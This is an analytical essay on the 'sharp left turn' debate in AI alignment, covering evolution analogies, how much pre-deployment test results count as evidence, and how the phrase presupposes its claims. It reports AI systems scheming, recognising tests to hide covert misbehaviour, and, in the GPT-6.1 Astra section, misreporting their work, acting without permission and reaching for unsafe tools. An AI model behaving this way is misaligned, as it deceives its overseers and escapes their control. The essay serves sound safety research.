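The comparison is older than the phrase "sharp left turn". In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined people who cared only about fitness. They would eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and they would avoid sweets if sweets harmed them. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were ill enough to be a burden. Yudkowsky notes that such minds are hard to build, since even evolutionary theorists need very abstract reasoning to connect a trait with reproductive success.

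Anyone who uses this history as evidence about AI has to decide which part of AI development each part of it stands for. Soares treats natural selection as the training, whereas Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, compares training with what a person learns in one lifetime:

| Human case | Soares's analogy | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | At most, an automated search for good settings |
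| Genome | The numbers that training adjusts | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| Innate drives, such as hunger | The model's goals | The reward signal that programmers write |
| Learning within one lifetime | What the model works out in use | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The model's behaviour in use | The trained model's behaviour |

The choice of analogy affects what would count as a failure of alignment. In Soares's analogy, hunger and lust are the goals the model ends up with, and they differ from what the training selected for. In Byrnes's, they are part of the training, and the open question is what a person comes to want after decades of learning under their influence. For example, a girl born with a taste for sugar might grow up to be a dentist and choose never to eat it.

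### The claims that Soares separates

People often answer Soares by pointing out that humans care about their children. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he replies that the dispute runs several claims together:

- People don't literally maximise their fitness, and they regularly give some of it up for other things.
- If an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good.
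- AIs won't by default leave people a significant share of the universe out of niceness.

Soares hopes nobody will dispute that people are not fitness maximisers. He asks readers to imagine an offer to kill them and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible, which would delight a real fitness maximiser. Byrnes similarly argues that if men maximised fitness, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate to sperm banks. According to a commenter on Soares's post, evolutionary psychologists have rejected the idea of fitness maximisers since the late 1980s, and instead assume that animals have particular adaptations, such as seeking food or protecting their young, that used to correlate with fitness.

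In a thought experiment from Soares, a child swaps DNA for a silicon body. Most parents would still love the child, so their love is separate from genetic fitness, even though the two usually went together in the past. He expects an AI's goals to diverge from human values in the same way, but much further, because a powerful optimiser pursues its goal to extremes, where small differences between two goals become large.

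Soares also reports a common reply, which is that an AI would live among other intelligent beings who treat it better if they can trust it, and that this might give it the honesty and fairness that similar pressures gave people. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves the argument for another time. The human example establishes his claim about people fairly well, but his claim about AI depends mostly on what happens when a system pursues a slightly wrong goal very hard, which no human has had enough power to test.

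### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala, in a 2023 essay that Byrnes discusses in his review, objects that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the thing selection aims at. A small example helps to show what it measures. Suppose that half the beetles in a wood are green and half are brown. Each green beetle leaves 1.2 offspring on average and each brown one leaves 1.5. If there are 100 of each, the next generation has 120 green beetles and 150 brown ones, and the brown share is:

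150 ÷ (120 + 150) = 55.6%

Both kinds have become more numerous, but green beetles now make up a smaller share of the population. If the averages had been 0.8 and 1.0 instead, the brown share would still have risen to 55.6%, although the population would have shrunk. The shares depend only on the ratio between the two averages, so a whole species can't raise its average fitness relative to itself, just as the runners in a race can't all finish ahead of the average.

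Selection can also reverse direction. When soot blackened the trees around English factories, dark moths survived better than light ones because birds had trouble seeing them. When the air became cleaner, light moths did better again. We can say that selection favoured fitness throughout, but the wing colour it favoured changed. On Sotala's view, selection likewise gave people a mixture of particular desires. People still like sweet food and sex, and most want children. Natural selection never favoured one thing consistently, so an AI developer who trained consistently for one thing might do better.

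One reply is that the moths' colours weren't arbitrary. Dark and light wings each spread when they helped moths survive and breed, so survival and breeding describe what selection favoured better than any colour does. Another is that Soares's argument never depended on new desires. The same taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks.

Soares agrees that natural selection can't want anything, but says this doesn't improve the situation, because an AI might decide that humans, with their conflicting wishes, aren't coherent enough to have clear goals either.

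Sotala's objection changes the lesson for developers. If trained dispositions tend to last while their results change, the dispositions that training rewards directly matter most. A model that earns high scores by pleasing its raters may keep pleasing people for as long as it runs, just as people keep liking sugar. Whether that would benefit anyone depends on what pleases them and what else the model can do.

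### Whether eight billion people are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that human evolution is an example of alignment succeeding. He measures natural selection's success by the number of copies of human genes, and says that if a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He compares Soares to a naive engineer who criticises one detail of a design without checking how well the whole design works. In his view, people didn't have to think about fitness, because their other motives produced an enormous number of people.

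Cannell adds that if intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we might expect to find ruined cities built by elephants or dinosaurs that became intelligent, stopped reproducing and died out. Nobody has found such ruins, but their absence is weak evidence about what usually happens, because we also know of no other species that built cities and kept reproducing. Cannell also grants that we wouldn't be here to discuss this if our ancestors had died out that way.

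A pseudonymous commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. A gene can even spread while it ruins its species. Suppose that animals without a certain gene leave 1.1 − 0.3*q* offspring each, where *q* is the share of animals that carry it, and that carriers always leave 10% more. One offspring per animal keeps the population steady. When a tenth of the animals carry the gene, those without it leave 1.07 offspring and carriers leave about 1.18, so both groups grow. Once all of them carry it, each leaves:

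1.1 × (1.1 − 0.3) = 0.88

The population then shrinks by 12% every generation. Carriers do better than their neighbours at every stage, so competition between them doesn't stop the gene. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre thought nearly all the selection that shaped humans came from competition between genes within the species.

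They continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where it became clear that Cannell was talking about humanity and TekhneMakre about individuals. Cannell finds it unremarkable that many people have no children, since in plenty of species most individuals never breed. TekhneMakre asks whether they could have had more offspring if they had tried. Many people today obviously could, since few men want to donate sperm and many couples who could raise children choose not to have any. Cannell mentions men who have gone to great lengths to father children by donation, sometimes committing serious crimes. TekhneMakre accepts most of these as real examples, but there are very few of them.

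TekhneMakre also questions whether the size of the human population is evidence of what people want. People built technology for their own reasons, and technology gave them the power to feed far more children. Power is useful for almost any purpose, so a large population could be a side effect. What people do once they can choose how many children to have is a better guide. According to Byrnes, women in most countries now average well below the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. Natural selection may eventually raise birth rates, since people who want large families pass on whatever made them want one. But selection works slowly, and people may change their own biology before that happens.

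Katja Grace uses a still broader measure of success in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She accepts that people have fewer children than they could, but says that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever keeps existing. She adds that humanity may last a very long time and spread to other galaxies. She finds it surprising that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago could take a species so far.

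One commenter isn't surprised, because surviving and settling the galaxy would help with almost anything people might want. They would be much more optimistic about AI if developers only needed it to pursue something it would find useful anyway. Another commenter says Grace's argument suggests that AIs will be very good at surviving, not that they will do what people trained them to do. These replies seem right, because an AI's flourishing would be of little help to a company that had lost control of it.

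Cannell's version is stronger, but it depends on there being many AIs. A population can serve a purpose well even if hardly any of its members do, because their separate failings partly cancel out. He concedes that the analogy fails if the first AI to pass some threshold takes over the world. He compares this to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He admits that the remaining 10% to 50% is a high risk of doom. He considers such a takeover unlikely, but Soares predicts that one AI could threaten the world almost alone. Much of their disagreement about evolution is therefore about whether one AI could get that far ahead.

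TekhneMakre also made a concession, and no longer thinks it makes sense to say that evolution has a goal of its own. The remaining argument is that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that pursue something else.

### Two training runs

Pope agrees that human values have little to do with fitness, but denies that this resembles an AI that behaves well in training and badly in use. He points out that nobody learned to live in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. People's brains learn throughout life from rewards and from their own wrong predictions, and a modern person's brain does this in modern surroundings from the start. He therefore regards ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same kind of system.

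Suppose one of two sister puppies grows up among sheep on a farm and the other grows up in a flat. If the dog from the flat is later terrified of sheep, that shows that upbringing matters, but it doesn't show how the farm dog would behave if she moved to town.

Pope also thinks the gap between human values and fitness was easy to predict, because natural selection never directly changes what a brain learns during its lifetime. AI developers, however, directly adjust the model thousands of times or more, based on the behaviour they care about.

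This is a good objection to Soares's version of the lag claim. He predicts that an AI that used to accept shutdown will begin to resist it, and nothing comparable happened to Stone Age hunters. But human history looks more like the version that Krakovna and her colleagues proposed, in which techniques that worked on earlier systems fail on later ones. Much the same genes that produced large families in one setting produce small ones in another. Similarly, a company that trains a new model by its old method might find that the method no longer works because the world has changed.

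### The story of Ev

In his review, Byrnes offers an analogy that he considers closer to AI training. He replaces natural selection with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes about as well as possible. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, including an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tries them out in Africa, adjusts the details until they do well, and goes away until 2025.

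When Ev returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike the attention span. She gave them a love of novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but they stay indoors and explore video game worlds. Byrnes notes that ice cream, social media and fentanyl all stimulate innate drives more directly than anything Ev had tested. Individuals can resist such things (he doesn't want any cocaine, for example), but he thinks cultures tend to drift towards them.

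Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, the drives for the rewards they choose, and her 100,000 years away for a period in which AIs work things out and act without people understanding or approving each step. The analogy compares human civilisation to a whole community of AIs that builds on its own discoveries, rather than to a single model that a company trains and releases. This largely avoids Pope's objection, because civilisation as a whole kept learning even though each person started from scratch.

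The story preserves one part of the analogy. A designer can choose sensible rewards for a learner, test the results, and still fail to foresee what the learner will want once it has created options that didn't exist during the tests. Ev's earlier creatures sometimes surprised her when the climate changed or a new species arrived. Humans surprised her far more because they transformed their own surroundings.

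The story doesn't establish that the result is bad for the designer. Byrnes imagines that people replace their DNA with a sturdier molecule, and asks whether Ev would mind. Ev is fictional, so readers can decide whether she wanted DNA in particular or anything that did the same job. Byrnes therefore calls questions about whether she is happy "very stupid". He is interested in her surprise, and in whether AI developers might have unpleasant surprises of their own.

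Ev's surprise also depends on how much foresight Byrnes gives her. She could hardly have predicted Coca-Cola, but a more thoughtful Ev might have guessed that people who love sugar would find ways to get more of it. Similarly, AI developers may not need to predict every detail if they can foresee the general kind of trouble. Byrnes hopes they will do better than Ev, but he expects some to be careless and thinks even careful ones will struggle to predict what an AI would do with options nobody has thought of. He also accepts that supervision would make a big difference, since developers don't have to leave an AI alone for 100,000 years as Ev did with her creations.

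### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith reviews the book's central argument in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* and calls natural selection one of their favourite reference points. As he presents the argument, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, much as human appetites happened to spread genes. Those drives lead to catastrophe once the AI becomes more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations.

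Carlsmith replies that natural selection couldn't have aimed people's motives at fitness, because people had no concept of fitness until quite recently. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean very early, from an enormous amount of human writing. He accepts that an AI can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks it is more likely to develop motives built around human concepts if it has those concepts from the start.

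This difference matters because Soares's example depends on the order of events. People found out about fitness long after they acquired their appetites, and by then they had no reason to adopt it as a goal. But they have always been able to recognise their own children, and most parents still look after them. Acquiring a concept early doesn't guarantee alignment, though, since a model that has a concept of honesty may still learn to flatter its raters.

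Carlsmith also argues that strange motives needn't be disastrous. He grants that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if an AI pursued long-term results as hard as it could. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which depends more on their attitude to certain actions than on the outcomes they pursue. An AI might refuse to seize power for reasons people would find bizarre and still be safe to use. He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which make mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

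The comparison with fitness is less worrying for an AI of this kind. People neglect fitness because they pursue other things, and an AI could likewise have odd tastes without wanting to resist its developers. But it would have to keep refusing in every dangerous situation it met, including ones unlike its training, and Carlsmith admits that strange motives make it harder to predict whether it would. An AI might also stick to the letter of its refusals and still find a harmful plan that they don't rule out.

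Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, though he says he speaks only for himself. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs could be safe, but agrees with them that it would be "extremely dangerous" to depend on strange drives to restrain systems smarter than people. If developers have to do this with early generations of AI, he wants them to switch quickly to another approach.

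## Whether good behaviour beforehand counts as evidence

A company that wants its AI to refuse to seize power can test for this before the turn. According to the no-warning claim, a good result is only weak evidence of what the AI will do once its capabilities have generalized. Soares predicts that AIs' scores on measures of alignment will keep improving before the turn and give people false reassurance.

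Soares compares chimpanzees with squirrels. Chimpanzees are better at following and learning from human cues, so they would do better on a test of cooperation. But he sees no particular reason to expect chimpanzees to be more willing than squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of genetic fitness if somebody made both species clever enough to understand it.

A more familiar case is a small insurer that has paid every claim for twenty years. Its customers can't tell from that record whether it will pay after a flood that hits the whole county at once, because ordinary years don't test its reserves. An insurer with almost no reserves could have the same record as one with large reserves.

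Like the insurer, the AI needn't have deceived anyone. People often confuse a sharp left turn with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI already has aims its developers wouldn't like and behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Soares's forecast also allows for an AI that sincerely accepts shutdown until new abilities give it a reason not to. Researchers might catch an AI that is pretending by examining its reasoning or convincing it that nobody is watching, but neither method would reveal a bad motive the AI doesn't have yet.

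### The charge that nothing could refute the forecast

In another footnote, Soares imagines a reader asking whether he will keep believing alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it's easy. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he wouldn't count against his view, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers others, and hopes to refer people back to the post when they cite them. Naming these results in advance is better than making exceptions afterwards, which would let him explain away any result.

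He admits that his view has an "inconvenient property". People who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it's too late, because people have already seen most of the evidence he expects to give advance warning.

He doesn't specify which capability thresholds might change his mind, so readers can't tell from his post whether the many abilities AI models have gained since June 2022 should have done so. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could also change his mind, and that test is more useful because it doesn't require waiting for the sharp left turn.

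Byrnes also doubts that observing or testing current models can settle the matter. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he compares the problem to predicting humanity's future. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can look into his own mind, yet he is "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in the future. An AI running a company would have to keep working out things that nobody could predict. Byrnes compares the changes this might cause to the way a person's values shift over decades, which asking the person one question would not reveal.

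### A calculation from even odds

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a turn is coming, and a new model then behaves well in all its tests. Let *g* be the chance of this result if a turn is coming, and *h* the chance if it isn't. Her new probability of a turn is:

0.5*g* ÷ (0.5*g* + 0.5*h*) = *g* ÷ (*g* + *h*)

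If she sets *h* at 0.99 and *g* at 0.95, her probability falls only to 49%. If she thinks a coming turn would usually show signs, she might set *g* at 0.6, and then it falls to 38%. She can use the same rule for a model that behaves badly, with 1 − *g* and 1 − *h* in place of *g* and *h*:

| Chance of good behaviour if a turn is coming | Belief in a turn after good behaviour | Belief in a turn after bad behaviour |
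|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49% | 83% |
| 0.60 | 38% | 98% |

Soares can therefore reasonably learn little from good behaviour if he has good grounds for expecting few warning signs. He and his critics can agree about every test result and still disagree about what *g* is.

The rule also means that anyone who takes bad behaviour as evidence for a turn has to take good behaviour as evidence against one, however slight. In the first row, the common good result shifts the regulator's estimate by one point, while the rare bad result shifts it by 33.

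Good results from ten models in a row may be only slightly stronger evidence than a good result from one, because the results probably aren't independent. Whatever kept the first model's tests from showing a problem would probably do the same for the next nine. If the results were independent, her probability would fall to 40% with the first value of *g* and below 1% with the second.

Some people did expect signs and changed their minds when none appeared. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses models such as DeepSeek R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Scheming here means performing well in training to protect one's own long-term goals. These models know a lot about AI training, have room to think about taking over, and sometimes cheat to get a higher score. Given that description in 2022, the author might have expected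 some of them to scheme. Yet their written reasoning shows no trace of scheming in ordinary training, even in a version of R1 whose developers didn't push the reasoning to look harmless.

In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming. He also asks how much he should expect that estimate to change as evidence comes in. The regulator would have to answer the same question before choosing *g*.

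### Perez and Nanda's case for early signs

In their 2022 post *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argue that the right measurements may give advance warning. They cite seven tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which scores jumped at a certain model size. Before the jump, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer had been rising smoothly. Perez and Nanda suggest tracking the probability of dangerous behaviour, such as seeking power, in the same way.

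Suppose a tester puts the same question to each new model 50 times, and the chance of a deceptive answer grows tenfold from one model to the next:

| Model | Chance of deception per answer | Chance that the tester sees any |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Third | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Fourth | 1 in 100 | 39% |

She would probably not see the behaviour in the first three models. If she read the probabilities directly, she would see them rise as soon as she had two models to compare, and developers could try out remedies before the behaviour became common. Perez and Nanda claim only that this could help people foresee whether a behaviour will appear, not when. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Jermyn also proposes studying a model's unlikely outputs, to learn about the timing of a turn.

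One commenter pointed out that the post shows smooth curves only for tasks where scores jumped. If tasks where scores never improved have equally smooth curves, nobody can use a smooth rise to predict which behaviour is about to appear. Another commenter proposed testing whether forecasters who hadn't seen a large model's results could predict them from smaller models. This commenter expected the forecasters to succeed, but Perez and Nanda hadn't run this test.

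A rising probability can also give a false alarm. In one example from Wei and colleagues' paper on emergent abilities, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both rose with scale before they diverged, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. A deceptive answer might become more likely for the same reason.

Scores that stay flat as models get larger can also be falsely reassuring. On a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size with the standard prompt. When the prompt led the models to reason step by step, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest to nearly 100% for the largest. Anyone who had tried only the standard prompt would have concluded that size made no difference.

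The objection closest to Soares's view is that an estimate of a chimpanzee's chance of inventing algebra would be extremely close to zero, and would give no warning that a closely related species was about to invent it. Nanda himself expects abrupt changes inside models to be important, though he isn't sure that something as complicated as deception would arise in a single step.

Perez and Nanda's method is most promising for behaviour that a model already shows a slight tendency towards. It could warn of some kinds of deception, which is a reason to set *g* below 0.95. To extend the method to an AI that learns to hide, one commenter suggests that testers should be suspicious if the probability of an alarming behaviour rises with model size and then starts to fall. Successful safety training would also produce a fall, so testers would still have to find out which had happened. And an AI that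 sincerely accepts shutdown, as in Soares's story, may have no measurable tendency to resist it.

### Models that recognise tests

Good test results are weaker evidence if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to pursue misaligned goals covertly. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Hobbhahn stresses that scheming is hard to train against because a schemer deceives the people training it.

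In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the models in their study sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and that this made covert misbehaviour less likely. A better score after training could therefore mean that a model had become more honest or better at spotting tests.

If the regulator sets *g* at 0.6, a coming turn has a 40% chance of showing signs. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the chance falls to about 4% (0.4 × 0.1). This raises *g* to about 0.96, so good behaviour again lowers her belief only to 49%. She could agree with Perez and Nanda that signs exist and still learn almost nothing from the tests.

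The finding also gives some reason for hope, because the researchers could detect this awareness by reading the models' written reasoning. That will help only as long as models' written reasoning reflects what drives their behaviour.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in internal alignment tests, sometimes by misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

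The model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

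This case counts against Soares's prediction about test scores, because a more capable model did worse on alignment tests and the result alarmed its developer. But it also gives some support to the lag claim, at least in Krakovna and her colleagues' version, because OpenAI's methods worked less well on the new model than on the old one.

Astra's bad behaviour should raise the regulator's belief in a turn by less than her table implies. The table gives at least 83%, but that figure depends on bad behaviour being very rare when no turn is coming. Astra's behaviour may have a fairly ordinary cause, since training it to finish its work could also have taught it to ignore limits that got in the way. If she thinks such behaviour has a 40% chance when a turn is coming and a 30% chance when one isn't, her belief rises from 50% to 57%.

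OpenAI's next steps may be more informative. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The next version could pass the tests because the cause is gone or because the model has learned what the tests reward. A pass would be much better evidence if OpenAI had found the cause first. OpenAI doesn't claim to be reassured, and it said in an earlier report that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

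### Calling current models "pre-left-turn"

Soares writes of "pre-left-turn AIs", and Byrnes of "pre-sharp-left-turn LLMs" (large language models). Both terms assume that a turn is coming, though the models' behaviour was supposed to help decide whether one is. A man who calls his neighbours' first ten happy years together "pre-divorce" makes the same kind of assumption. He could be right, but nothing in those years supports the name, and an eleventh happy year wouldn't make him drop it.

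Byrnes uses "left turn" to mean the arrival of AIs that keep learning on their own. The term therefore assumes that current models don't yet do this and that later ones will. He argues for both points in his review, so he has more excuse than the neighbour. Soares also includes the failure of alignment in the term's meaning. Someone who borrows the term from either of them may not have considered the arguments for what it assumes.

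The regulator can't use such a label in her calculation without deciding the result. If she is already certain of a turn, her starting probability is 1 instead of 0.5, and Bayes's rule gives:

(1 × *g*) ÷ (1 × *g* + 0 × *h*) = 1

Her answer stays at 1 whatever the model does in its tests. If she described the models as "not yet able to learn on their own", researchers could check that description, and she could still ask whether a sharp left turn was coming.

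## How the wording takes the claims for granted

The word "the" can have the same effect as a prefix such as "pre-", but it is easier to overlook. Suppose a start-up founder tells an investor, "Our method survives the sharp left turn." The investor will probably ask how he knows the method works. She is less likely to ask whether a turn is coming, because he mentioned it as if they had already agreed on that.

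### Presupposition and the test for it

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. Linguists test for one by denying the sentence or turning it into a question, because a presupposition usually remains after either change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) applies the test to "It's the knave that stole the tarts." A person who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" doesn't accuse the knave, but still seems to believe that there is a knave and that somebody stole the tarts.

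The founder's sentence gives these results:

| Sentence | Does the method work? | Is a turn coming? |
|---|---|---|
| "Our method survives the sharp left turn." | Yes | Yes |
| "Our method doesn't survive the sharp left turn." | No | Yes |
| "Does our method survive the sharp left turn?" | Open | Yes |
| "Maybe our method survives the sharp left turn." | Open | Yes |
| "If our method survives the sharp left turn, we'll be rich." | Open | Yes |
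| "If there is a sharp left turn, our method survives it." | Yes, if a turn comes | Open |

Only the last sentence leaves open whether a turn is coming. The founder and the investor could disagree, one saying "yes, it does" and the other "no, it doesn't", without either of them questioning the turn.

The investor has to say more than yes or no to reject the presupposition. She could say, "It doesn't survive the sharp left turn, because there won't be one," which is slightly odd but makes sense. The founder can't add the same words to his own claim, because "Our method survives the sharp left turn, but there won't be one" sounds like a contradiction.

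Many other words work in a similar way. Anyone who says that China has stopped stockpiling metals takes for granted that it used to stockpile them. Someone who says that researchers have stopped ignoring the sharp left turn takes for granted both that they used to ignore it and that there is such a turn.

### How listeners come to accept it

The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation of why people so rarely object. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has exactly one king. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) noted that it is surprisingly hard for such a sentence to fail, even when listeners haven't already agreed to what it presupposes. The missing presupposition "springs into existence" when somebody says the sentence, as long as nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. For example, if a colleague says she is late because her sister's car broke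 down, nobody stops her to ask whether she has a sister.

Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball. In a conversation, people who act as if something had been agreed often bring about the agreement. In baseball, a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

The order of clauses matters for the same reason. "Fred has children, and all Fred's children are asleep" sounds normal, but "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd because the first half already presupposes that he has children.

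If the investor asks about the price without questioning the turn, they can then talk about what the company will do before and after the turn. She can still ask later why the founder expects one, but she will then seem to be going back on something she had accepted. Lewis mentions that each side in a debate tries to get the other to presuppose parts of its case. The founder may not be doing this on purpose. He may just have spent two years among people who talk this way.

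The investor may not know which claims she has left unchallenged. If the founder learned the phrase from the Alignment Forum's tag page, he is taking the reach and lag claims for granted, and if he learned it from AISafety.info, he is also assuming the suddenness claim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accommodation works only if the new information isn't contentious or otherwise remarkable. If a colleague says she is late because of her sister, listeners will accept that she has a sister, but if she blames her giraffe, they will question whether she has one. The forecast that developers will lose control of a very capable AI is contentious, so people who know the debate will probably notice when somebody takes it for granted. Newcomers are more likely to miss it. A student who hears about "the Krebs cycle" in her first biology lecture rightly assumes that biologists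 have established it, and she might assume the same about "the sharp left turn".

People can also go along with a presupposition without believing it. Lewis says they may take it for granted only "for the sake of the argument". The investor could discuss the turn while privately thinking it's nonsense.

### Soares's wording in June and July 2022

In June, Soares predicted "some sort of 'sharp left turn'" before he relied on one. His later phrase "that sharp left turn" refers back to the prediction, in a story that begins with "Suppose". It is ordinary English to refer back in this way, as when someone who thinks there is a mouse in the kitchen goes on to wonder what the mouse is eating.

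The July sequel instead begins with Soares listing what his last post "described", starting with "the sharp left turn that comes when your system slides into" general capabilities. The next item is "the fact that alignment doesn't generalize similarly well at this turn". By writing "the fact that", Soares treats the lag claim as settled, just as he treats the turn itself as settled by writing "the sharp left turn". Both had been predictions in June, so "predicted" would have been more accurate than "described".

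He hedges the last item, saying that the turn "seems likely to break" many of a system's existing alignment properties, but he doesn't hedge the claim that the turn will happen. People who had read the June post knew where the claims came from, while anyone who started with the sequel saw them presented as already known. Soares does warn, though, that he isn't trying to justify his whole background view.

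In the rest of the sequel, Soares assesses other researchers' plans through imaginary dialogues. An imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests training AIs to be truthful, and Soares asks, "And how do you keep it in there, after that sharp left turn?" Any direct answer accepts that the turn will happen, just as any direct answer to the founder's question would.

Soares words his reply to another plan more carefully. The plan is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers can catch the first when it begins to consider deceiving them. He asks readers to suppose that developers have built the second system and that the first then takes "a sharp left turn". A reader can agree that the plan would fail in that case without expecting such a turn to happen.

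The sequel also contains the kind of objection that stops accommodation. An imaginary researcher, whom Soares calls a fairly straw version of people like Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, tells him, "You seem awfully confident in this sharp left turn thing," and doubts that a system's trained goals will fail to generalise. Soares replies that on his model the hard problem arises by default, though he grants that clever ideas might be enough to deal with it. He then asks whether the researcher has "any specific ideas for tackling the hard problem", which takes for granted the problem the researcher has just doubted.

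He is more accommodating towards an imaginary Vivek Hebbar, telling him that it's fine not to believe in the problem and that he would like to hear why. He adds, though, that an objection to the problem's existence isn't a proposed solution. This is true, but if the objection is correct, no solution is needed.

Soares makes the opposite complaint about some of the plans. He says the plan with the second system is "implicitly assuming" that most capability gains come from slow training, in a world where AIs don't take sharp left turns. If he is right, its supporters have also taken something for granted, without a telltale word such as "the". A developer who says "We'll fix the model's mistakes as they come up" is assuming they will come up slowly enough to fix. Skeptics should therefore check their own wording for such assumptions too.

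### What "if" and "on my model" can do

The word "if" blocks a presupposition only when the doubtful thing is itself the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts." A person could say this even if there were no knave, because "the knave" refers only to the one just supposed. In the same way, the founder could say "If there is a sharp left turn, our method survives it" to an investor who doesn't expect one. But "If our method survives the sharp left turn, we'll be rich" still presupposes the turn, because the condition is only whether the method survives.

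The word "would" can carry a supposition into the next sentence. "A wolf might come to the door. It would eat you" makes sense. "A wolf might come to the door. It's brown" doesn't, because the second sentence assumes there is a wolf. Similarly, "A sharp left turn might come. It would break our method" leaves open whether the turn will come, but changing the second sentence to "It's going to break our method" would take the turn for granted.

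"On my model" attributes a belief to the speaker, so a listener can accept that Soares's model includes a turn without expecting one herself. Attribution works less reliably when people report somebody else's belief. If Wilma says that Barney believes his sister is drunk, most listeners will conclude that Barney has a sister, not just that he thinks he does. Similarly, "Soares thinks human feedback won't survive the sharp left turn" tends to suggest that the person reporting his view expects a turn too. The reporter can avoid this by saying "Soares thinks there will be a sharp left turn and that human feedback won't survive it", which attributes both beliefs only to Soares.

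The hedge also has to cover the right part of the sentence. In the June post, Soares writes that "on my model" one of the most central technical challenges is "the issue that capabilities generalize better than alignment". In July, he again starts with "on my model", then says that the field has to solve "how capabilities generalize further than alignment", along with other problems. He probably meant the hedge to cover everything after it. But a reader could easily think that only the importance of the problem is his opinion, and that everyone already knows capabilities generalize better than alignment. Similarly, if someone says, "In my opinion, the worst thing about the leak is the noise," listeners assume that there is a leak and that only the complaint about the noise is opinion.

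### The picture in the phrase

Even when a sentence makes the claim conditional with an "if", the phrase still suggests a vehicle suddenly changing course. "Turn" implies a single event at an identifiable point. That fits OpenMind's story well but fits badly with a spread of capabilities that takes ten years and affects chemistry long before law.

"Sharp" suggests that the change will be fast, although a sharp turn in a road is just a tight one and can be taken slowly. Some people who use the phrase don't expect a fast change, but the word still suggests one to anyone who hasn't read their definition.

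"Left" suggests that the vehicle was on the correct course until it turned. This doesn't quite match Soares's view that the leap in capabilities reveals that the system's alignment was already shallow. A closer comparison might be a woman who boards the wrong bus to the hospital and doesn't notice for ten stops, until the road to the hospital turns left and the bus continues straight ahead on its usual route.

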